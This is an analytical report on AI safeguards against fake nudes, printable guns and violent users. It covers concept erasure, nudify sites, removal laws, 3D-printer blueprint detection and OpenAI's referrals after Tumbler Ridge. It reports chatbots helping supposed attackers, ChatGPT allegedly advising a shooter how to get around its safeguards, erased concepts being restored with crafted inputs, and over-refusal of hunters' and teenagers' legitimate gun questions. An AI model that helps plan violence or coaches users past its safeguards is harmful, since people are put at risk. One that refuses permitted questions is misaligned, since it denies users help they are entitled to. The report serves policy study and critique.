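Since nobody can screen a downloaded model's output, some researchers have tried to remove its ability to draw nudes before release. An image generator of the common type, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and cleans it up over many small steps. At each step it predicts what to remove, and the prompt changes that prediction. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) retrains the model so that a word such as "nudity" pushes the picture the opposite way:

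new prediction = plain prediction − η × (concept prediction − plain prediction)

The plain prediction is the original model's output with no prompt, and the concept prediction is its output when prompted for nudity. The difference between them is the effect of that prompt. Subtracting this difference, multiplied by a strength η, steers the picture away from nudity. The change is in the model's weights, so a user can't undo it by deleting a filter.

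Erasing a concept from an image model is less durable than it sounds. Pham and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods and found that none had removed the concept completely. They could bring it back with specially constructed inputs, without changing the model's weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) found that a model could also relearn an erased concept after further training on apparently unrelated pictures, so an honest developer might restore it by accident. Someone who deliberately trains the model on explicit pictures can restore it even more easily.

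Erasure is still useful for a company that hosts its own model, because it reduces accidental nudity and leaves less for the other checks to catch. With an open-weight model, the first person to reverse it has to do some work, but everyone else can then download the altered copy. The developer also can't recall older versions.

### App stores, advertisers, hosts and payment firms

A nudify business needs customers, servers and a way to take money, and other companies can cut these off. Advertising may be the most vulnerable point. 404 Media reported in January 2025 that one nudify site, Crush, got about 90% of its traffic from ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta sued the company behind it that June. A site this dependent on ads can't easily replace the visitors they bring, though people who already know the address can still use it.

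Hosting firms can do more to disrupt these sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed in 2025 because, according to its farewell notice, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and data had been lost. This is the clearest case of a supplier ending a major site, but the forum's members kept their software and could regroup elsewhere.

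Pressure from payment companies has had mixed results. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models and add-ons, banned models that imitate real people, citing this pressure and new laws. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models re-uploaded to Hugging Face. But the models no longer had a large community around them, and an occasional user would have had more trouble finding one.

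Courts can push these suppliers to act. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten sites were offline or no longer available in California, according to the city attorney's office. Nobody has published a count of fake nudes made before and after one of these actions, so the reduction, if any, is unknown. Visitors to a closed site may switch to another.

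Apple and Google have inconsistently enforced their policies against nudifying apps. Engadget reported that they removed some from other developers but left Grok in their stores throughout January. Stores have a commercial reason to treat a famous app more leniently than an obscure one, but Grok's fame also let it do far more harm.

### Taking down images that already exist

When prevention fails, the victim has to get the picture removed. StopNCII's fingerprints only help on participating websites, and anyone who still has the original photo can make a new nude with a different fingerprint in a minute.

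Reporting an image to a platform works much better when the law pressures the platform to act quickly. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in three weeks. The test was small and covered only one platform. Copyright seldom helps the victim of a fake nude, because the photographer usually owns the rights to the original picture.

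Of the 101 sampled Grok images that CCDH judged to show children, 29 were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, its image remained available at its direct address.

Search engines can preserve traces of deepfake pornography after the sites that hosted it are gone. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that about one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. The phrase also covers another 26 who had search entries left over from sites that no longer existed, which can still embarrass someone but are a much smaller harm. The team wants search engines to drop every result for a website once the authorities have seized it.

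### Laws on images and laws on tools

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

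The Act would have reached only a fraction of what Grok produced, even if the removal duty had been in force that January. It covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so an ordinary bikini edit falls outside it. It doesn't ban nudify software, and it doesn't apply to a picture that someone makes but doesn't share. Civil-liberties groups also worry about wrongful removals. Platforms have little time to check a complaint and face no liability for taking down a lawful picture in good faith, so it is easiest to remove whatever anyone complains about. That is a real drawback, but X's record on the 25 reports of non-consensual nudity suggests that leaving the decision to platforms was worse.

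Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. However, since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

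The second condition matters more because it can cover a general-purpose editor that isn't marketed as a nudifier. A future Grok that reliably produced nudes of real people would seem to qualify. Bikini edits are again doubtful, since they may not show intimate parts.

A further clause limits how far the ban reaches open-weight models, because the foreseeable outcome must be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". The ban probably doesn't cover a developer whose released model needs substantial retraining before it will produce nudes, but it does cover anyone who retrains that model and offers the result as a nudify service. It is less clear whether adding a ready-made file from the internet counts as significant modification, since this takes little skill. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

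The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, it is whichever is lower. A small nudify business with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, which might not deter it.

Collecting even that depends on enforcement, which national authorities share with the EU's AI Office. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority (Grüne, 2026). Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be down.

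One day is too soon to judge a ban, but the audit gives a baseline for measuring its effect later. An operator outside Europe may ignore a fine, so the Commission's best chance is probably with the companies that bring these sites their visitors. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Unlike most nudify sites, these companies all have a large European business to lose.

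## Firearm and 3D-printing designs

A printable gun, like a fake nude, depends on products from several companies. A chatbot or a text-to-CAD tool, which turns a written description into a 3D computer design, might create the file, and a website might share it. Preparation software then converts the design into instructions that a 3D printer follows to build the object in thin layers. Each company has different evidence. The chatbot's maker has the user's words, the website has a finished file, and the printer may receive only a long list of movements.

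Refusing to create the file matters less for guns than for fake nudes, because gun designs are already available online (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*), while a fake nude of a particular woman doesn't exist until someone makes it. If a chatbot won't draw a pistol frame, the user may just find one through a search engine. Refusals probably matter more when someone wants advice on choosing a weapon or planning an attack.

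### How chatbots handle questions about guns

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies forbid developing weapons, while Google's and SpaceXSI's cover guns only through general clauses. None of the four forbids ordinary questions about guns, which might come from hunters, students, crime writers or people who have just read the news. OpenAI accepts that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts, and says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish these discussions from ones that are moving towards a threat.

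Safe completion, which is based on how much harm an answer could do, suits most of these questions. A model can explain how the first printed pistol affected the law, which cartridges a state allows for deer hunting, or whether a home-made gun needs a serial number, because none of those answers helps anyone build a weapon.

Repair requests are harder to judge because the owner of an old shotgun that jams and someone planning an illegal alteration may ask about the same parts. A cautious model might describe the likely causes, explain how to make the gun safe and recommend a gunsmith. That would satisfy most owners but irritate a competent hobbyist. Read strictly, Anthropic's ban on modifying weapons could rule out even help that a gun shop would readily give.

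Anthropic's published refusal scores are averages across 16 policy areas, so Claude could refuse many legitimate questions from deer hunters without changing the overall figure much.

### OpenAI's limits of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on ChatGPT, which it said would begin to take effect within weeks. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that could be misused, even when they show no sign of violent intent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. AI companies were then facing growing scrutiny over young users and their own role in detecting threats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

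The teenage limits depend on OpenAI's estimate of each user's age, which it bases on signals such as behaviour. An adult wrongly treated as under 18 can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't give the rate of such mistakes. If the system misclassified only 1% of adults, one million of every 100 million adult users would have to verify their age or accept the answers given to teenagers.

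The rule could also harm some teenagers if it leads ChatGPT to refuse questions about gun safety. Many places let teenagers hunt, and a 16-year-old who asks how to unload or store a rifle safely is asking for practical information about a weapon. Whether ChatGPT answers will depend on how OpenAI interprets "could be misused".

Other limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". When anyone, including a historian, asks about a past mass attack or its perpetrators, ChatGPT will leave out some details, even if other websites publish them. It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how the attacker got them, or compare attacks in detail by the harm they caused. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

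Ignoring the user's reason is defensible because the model can't check it and a historian has other sources, although the admirer does too. The rule may help most in long conversations, where a chatbot would otherwise keep supplying more detail.

OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and may pause the account after several such chats. If recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs. Crime novelists could plausibly trigger them often in their normal work.

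A stricter policy doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. Earlier in October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had found that safeguards in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

### Tests with supposed attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. CCDH researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

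Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers.

DeepSeek ended one conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" even though the researchers had signalled an interest in violence. Because DeepSeek already had the evidence it needed to refuse, this is a worse failure than misjudging an ambiguous question, and better detection of hidden intent wouldn't fix it.

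The test is weak evidence about current products, because the companies have since replaced most of those models. It also reveals little about over-refusal, because the main result is how often a chatbot helped, and a chatbot that refused every question about rifles would have scored perfectly.

A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services, reported that three in five AI models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The two results aren't comparable because each group chose its own requests and pass mark. Both tests covered help with attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a chatbot would design a gun part.

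Checking the user's prompt is not enough for a text-to-CAD tool, because a prompt may describe a shape without mentioning its purpose. The tool's developer can also check the finished design, much as OpenAI checks finished images. This requires the same shape-recognition software that a website or printer would use.

### Websites that share designs

Thingiverse, one of the largest libraries of free printable designs, has long banned weapons in its terms of use. It removed gun parts in December 2012, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. In July 2025, under pressure from the Manhattan district attorney's office, the site agreed to scan uploads automatically and remove gun blueprints.

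A website is a good place for this check. Thousands of people may download the same file, so one correct decision can prevent thousands of copies, and it is worth a moderator's time to spend a few minutes on a doubtful case. The uploader usually adds a title and description, which are useful evidence, and other users can report the file. The uploader can also appeal if the site makes a mistake.

But removing a file from Thingiverse doesn't remove copies on other sites, so some states use the law against distributors. In California, the attorney general and local government lawyers can already sue people who knowingly distribute digital code for making guns, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). New York has made it a felony to distribute such code without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, as Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground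 Against Ghost Guns*.

### How software can recognise a gun part

A printable design usually describes an object's surface as a mesh of triangles. Software called a slicer cuts this shape into layers and writes the movements that the printer will make. A website or a slicer can examine the shape directly, but a printer that receives only the movements would first have to reconstruct the shape, either on its own small processor or on a remote server.

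*Blueprint detection* is software that checks a 3D-printing file for firearms or firearm parts before anyone prints it. The simplest version looks for the file's exact fingerprint on a list of known gun files. This is quick and almost never flags a harmless file, but it recognises only exact copies of a listed file. The same design saved with two different programs can have unrelated fingerprints. The instructions that direct the printer's movements vary even more, because they depend on the printer and its settings.

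Shape comparison measures the object itself. In *Shape Distributions* (2002), Osada and colleagues describe one of the simpler methods. Software picks many random pairs of points on the object's surface, measures the straight-line distance between the points in each pair, and works out what share of the distances falls into each range. Turning the object over changes none of the distances, so it doesn't affect the result. One way to compare two objects is to add up the differences between their shares:

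difference = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first and second objects' shares in the first range, and n is the number of ranges. The software flags a design if its difference from any part in a library of known gun parts is below a threshold.

In an invented example with four ranges, a library part has shares of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. An altered copy has 10%, 35%, 35% and 20%, a difference of 0.10. A shelf bracket has 15%, 40%, 30% and 15%, which also differs from the library part by 0.10. Any threshold loose enough to catch the altered copy will also block the bracket. Commercial systems use far more detailed descriptions and could probably separate these two. But the same problem arises whenever a harmless object is closer to a library part than an altered gun part is, and pipes and wall hooks are obvious candidates.

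Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells geometric search software, told Lieb that the technology is "mature" and ready for the job. That may well be true for finding similar parts in an engineering catalogue, where a person looks through the results and picks one, but a printer would have to accept or reject each design without human review. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies trees and flowers from a photo. The comparison explains the method well, but misidentifying a tree matters less than a printer's mistake would.

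A trained shape classifier learns from labelled examples of gun parts and other objects, then scores new shapes by how much they resemble gun parts in general. It could therefore recognise a new design that isn't close to any single item in the library. Like a text classifier, it needs many harmless examples that resemble the forbidden ones, or it will learn to block harmless objects such as ordinary tubes. Li and colleagues (2018) reported in *C3PO* that neural networks could recognise weapons in images derived from printing instructions. Their database came from only 22 objects, far too few to show how a classifier would handle the wide variety of things people print.

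All these methods work less well when someone prints the parts of a gun as separate jobs, because a single part may not be recognizable as part of a gun. A manufacturer could combine the evidence from many jobs, as account-level review does for conversations, but it would need a record of everything its customers print, and many printers work without an account.

Lieb's report gives no recall or false positive rate for any blueprint detector, and neither New York's law nor California's sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. This is a serious omission because almost all the designs people print are harmless. According to Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, the world has more than 3 million 3D printers. Suppose 3 million printers each run 100 jobs a year, and one job in 100,000 makes a gun part. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would stop 2,700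 of the 3,000 gun jobs and wrongly block about 3 million others, so fewer than one block in 1,000 would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the wrongly blocked jobs to about 30,000, but still only about 8% of blocks would be correct.

A printer's mistaken block could also be hard to correct. A student whom Doubao blocks during the gaokao can try again after the exam, but a printer that mistakes a bracket for a gun part will presumably keep rejecting it. The printer provisions in the two laws don't mention appeals, though the eventual standards could add them.

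### New York's law

New York enacted its printer rules as part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). It was the first state to require blocking technology in 3D printers, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws (*New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline*, 2026). California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Neither state's sales ban has taken effect yet.

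| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether blocking can work | A working group of experts | The state's Department of Justice, from standards published by ASTM International |
| Who sets the binding standard | A state agency, on the working group's advice | The Department of Justice |
| What a printer must refuse to make | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
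| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues guidance or rules |
| Stated exemption | Buyers with both state and federal gun licences | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| If blocking isn't feasible | No rules until the working group decides that it is | The state may stop checking after 1 July 2029 |

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the timetable. State bodies had 90 days to convene a working group with experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms regulation and consumer safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state then has nine months to turn them into rules. If the timetable started in late May 2026 and each step takes the full time allowed, the sales ban will begin in late May 2029. If the group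 instead reports that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group finds that it is.

The law's definition of a printer includes machines that follow a digital design to cut a shape out of a block of material, so computer-controlled milling machines appear to need blocking technology too.

New York may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers and software developers. Detectors can't be tested properly without such a collection. Because the state wants to keep working gun designs from the public, the law requires safeguards against unauthorised access and forbids recipients from passing the files on.

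The ban on sales appears in a separate provision, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The attorney general can ask a court to stop a seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The provision also sets a $5,000 penalty for each unlawful product, but only for a "gun industry member", so it's unclear whether an ordinary electronics shop would have to pay it. A licensed gunsmith who wants an unrestricted printer must get written permission from the attorney general before buying one.

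### Why California's ban may never start

California's sales ban depends on whether ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for industry, issues standards for blocking technology. By 1 July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must begin checking every quarter whether ASTM has done so. If it has, and the standards demonstrate that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The sales ban starts a year later.

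If the department finds a suitable standard on 1 July 2027 and takes all the time it is allowed, the ban would start in July 2030. If the standard appeared just before the cut-off on 1 July 2029, the ban could start as late as mid-2032. If ASTM publishes nothing by the cut-off, the department can stop looking and the ban may never take effect.

An earlier version of the bill was much stricter. The version before the Senate in June would have banned any printer without blocking technology and any model not on a state list of approved printers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The ban had a fixed date of 1 December 2029. Legislators amended the bill twice in August, replacing that date with the ASTM condition, and the Assembly gave final approval by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

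The condition has a sensible purpose, because legislators are poorly placed to judge whether a printer can recognise a gun part, and the earlier version would have banned sales on a set date whether or not anyone had built a working detector. But the Act can't oblige ASTM, a private organisation, to write a standard, so the ban might never start if ASTM doesn't act.

Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, considers an ASTM standard very unlikely and says that without one the bill is "effectively neutered". He writes for a 3D-printing news site, is openly pleased at this prospect, and gives no evidence of ASTM's plans. He also says the waiting period ends in July 2027, but it runs two years longer. He is still right about what would happen to the bill without a standard.

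New York could finish its rules first without triggering any action in California. The California department may borrow another state's standards when it writes its requirements, but only after ASTM has acted. New York's rules may have more effect through the market. Farrar expects the two states to put enough pressure on manufacturers that they add blocking technology everywhere.

Both bans apply to sales, so people can keep using the printers they already own. They might not be allowed to sell them, though, because neither ban has an exception for second-hand machines. A Californian who wants to sell a ten-year-old printer might need the department to create an exception.

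### Untraceable guns and casual makers

Supporters of these laws worry about *ghost guns*, home-made weapons without serial numbers. Police can't easily trace them, and the maker doesn't go through the background check that a licensed dealer must run. Printing therefore gives children and people with serious criminal convictions a way to get a gun that no dealer would sell them. *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* and Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) present printer rules as a way to cut off this supply, and Everytown says police in California are recovering printed guns and illegal parts more and more often.

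The best-known national figures show that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, about 17 times as many. These figures include guns assembled from kits, and the US Department of Justice report that contains them doesn't specify how many were printed. Some of the rise may also reflect police forces getting better at recognising and reporting privately made guns. But the report does say that criminals are using printed guns more often, so the trend is probably real.

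Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and another six require serial numbers, according to Everytown figures that Lieb cites. A printer that blocks gun designs would make those laws harder to break. Decker replies that criminals will find another way to make guns. His association supports both states' legislation even though he says that "it's not going to work" and calls it a political statement.

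Farrar gives the supporters' answer that a small obstacle can discourage most would-be makers even if it can't stop a determined one. This seems plausible for a teenager with a downloaded file and a shop-bought printer, but much less so for someone who makes guns to sell. The laws' effect would therefore depend on how many printed guns come from casual makers, which the recovery figures don't show.

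The National Rifle Association objects that the laws restrict people who are allowed to make guns. If manufacturers put the same software in every printer, it would restrict people even in states where home gunmaking is legal. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes an argument that the state should prosecute people who make illegal things and leave tool owners alone, since nobody requires a lathe to "phone home" before it cuts metal. Supporters can reply that prosecution comes after the gun exists, and that an untraceable gun is hard to connect to its maker. New York's definition may already cover a computer-controlled lathe.

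### Privacy, open-source firmware and speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, leads much of the opposition. Its article *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* calls print blocking unfeasible and says it will damage competition, free expression and privacy. Both states have partly conceded the point about feasibility by making their bans depend on someone showing that the technology works. The other objections would apply even if the technology worked perfectly.

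The software has to examine everything people print to find the rare gun part. Rory Mir of the EFF warns that checking designs on a remote server would expose artists' and companies' unpublished work. Neither law requires a printer to send designs to the state or to report a blocked job, and a check on the owner's computer would avoid most of the danger. But a local check would put the detector, and some description of the forbidden parts, on millions of machines, while New York wants to keep its library under tight control. Whoever writes the standards will have to compromise between protecting owners' designs and protecting the library.

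Many owners replace their printer's firmware, the software that runs it, with open-source versions to fix faults or add features. An earlier version of AB 2047 would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology, and the EFF argued that this would in effect criminalise such replacements, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The EFF somewhat overstated the risk, because the offence described in the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* required an intent to manufacture firearms. Legislators later dropped the offence.

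Both laws define blocking technology as something capable of "ensuring" that a printer won't start a job until software has checked the file. A printer whose owner can install any firmware may not meet that definition, and New York's working group has to recommend safeguards against circumvention. Manufacturers could respond by locking their printers, which would affect every owner, including people who never print anything resembling a gun, and make old machines harder to repair.

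Free-speech advocates are also concerned about New York's law making it a felony to distribute gun code, which Farrar says could apply to journalists and researchers who study ghost guns. California's Act exempts people who share such files solely to develop and test blocking technology. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on gun-building kits but did not address whether the code for a gun is protected speech.

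Advocates also fear that the list of forbidden prints will grow. A detector built for guns could block protest symbols, replacement parts or fan art if someone added them to its library. Farrar knows of no current plans to do this. A state would need new legal authority to require it, but a manufacturer could do it without that authority, and one that sells its own spare parts might want to stop customers from printing them.

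New York's working group could settle much of the argument about feasibility before the ban begins. It could run the candidate detectors on several hundred thousand ordinary designs and on the state's library of gun files, then publish the false positive rate and the recall, though the law doesn't require it to publish either.

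## How a flagged account reaches the police

Neither New York nor California requires a 3D printer to report a gun design that it blocks, so the police may never learn of the attempt. A chatbot company, by contrast, can tell the police who a user is and what they typed if its staff think the user may be about to hurt someone. Much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI decides whether to do this came out after a user it had banned, but not reported, carried out a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

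### From flag to referral

That April, OpenAI described how a flagged account reaches the police. After an automated flag and a first human review, a small subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

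Deciding whether to ban a user is easier than deciding whether to refer them to the police, because a ban depends on what the user has already typed. For a referral, staff have to predict what the user will do, and they usually know nothing about the user beyond their chats. A threat assessment team at a school or in a police force can ask relatives, teachers and colleagues about the person.

When a company bans someone without referring them to the police, it also loses track of that person. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones (2026) that people often get round a ban and carry on. In one recent case, somebody got round a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

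Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision. The company doesn't describe any way to contest a referral to the police. Letting users contest one beforehand would be hard, since warning a dangerous person could defeat the purpose, so a user's first chance to object may come after the police make contact.

For teenagers, OpenAI has an option short of calling the police. Constantin reported that since July it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI treats self-harm differently from violence, and under its August 2025 policy it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

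This process may hardly cover workplace accounts. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely keep OpenAI from accessing their content. The company reserves the right to monitor those accounts for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". That could be a serious gap, because one threat assessment leader had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work.

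Anthropic publishes figures for bans, appeals and reports of child sexual abuse material, and Google describes its enforcement in general terms, but neither company says how often it reports violent users to the police. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones about urgent cases involving chatbots other than ChatGPT, but declined to name them.

### Too many chats for the reviewers

A case is most likely to get stuck with the human reviewers. A "tiny group" has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

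ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so even a very selective classifier would create a lot of work for reviewers. If it flagged one query in a million for possible violence, and a reviewer needed ten minutes to read each one in context, the 2,500 daily flags would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts. At one flag in 100,000 queries, the reviews would take about 520 shifts a day. If only 2% of the flags were correct, reviewers would spend about 98% of their time on harmless conversations.

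OpenAI could shorten the queue by raising the classifier's threshold, but then its reviewers would never see some of the dangerous accounts. It could also hire more reviewers, though that would mean more strangers reading private chats.

OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

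Some warnings come too late for human review. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. In chat logs obtained by WCTV, a local television station, the suspect asked ChatGPT how to operate a shotgun three minutes before the shooting began. Only a refusal by the model could have come in time. His earlier conversations gave reviewers a better chance, because they included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters in court, and a question about when the student union was busiest. OpenAI identified the account after the attack and gave the information to the police.

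A quick review is not necessarily a good one. In her lawsuit over her ex-boyfriend's harassment, Jane Doe alleges that a reviewer took only a day to clear the account that OpenAI's system had flagged.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to the same investigation, cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of them urged the company's leaders to do it (Christian, *OpenAI Flagged a Mass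 Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*). The leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the town's secondary school before killing herself. She injured about 25 other people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

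OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered alerting the police the year before, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The fullest official account of the decision is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) confirmed that human reviewers had considered a referral as well as a ban, and had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

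O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today, because it had made its criteria more flexible. Staff can now judge that a risk may be imminent even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This is a very broad use of "imminent", since the attack came eight months after the ban. In practice, the new test must cover dangers whose timing nobody can predict.

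She dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which seems to put at least some of it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. It would have taken little work compared with screening new traffic, since the company had already identified these users.

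In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who come back, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. Lowering those thresholds would send reviewers more cases like Van Rootselaar's, but also more innocent ones.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town's local newspaper. He said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman didn't concede that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, or that anyone had overruled the company's investigators.

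The victims' lawyers do make that second claim. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and that people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

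Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations plays no part in such cases. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but can't vouch for first-hand, so his involvement is only an allegation so far. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral. The *Journal*'s report that employees urged one is consistent with the lawsuits.

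In September, Mother Jones published what it said were details of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. In the magazine's account, ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot telling her that she could "still be twisted" as long as she was clever about it. A lawsuit also describes a conversation from spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts to ChatGPT, according to *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026).

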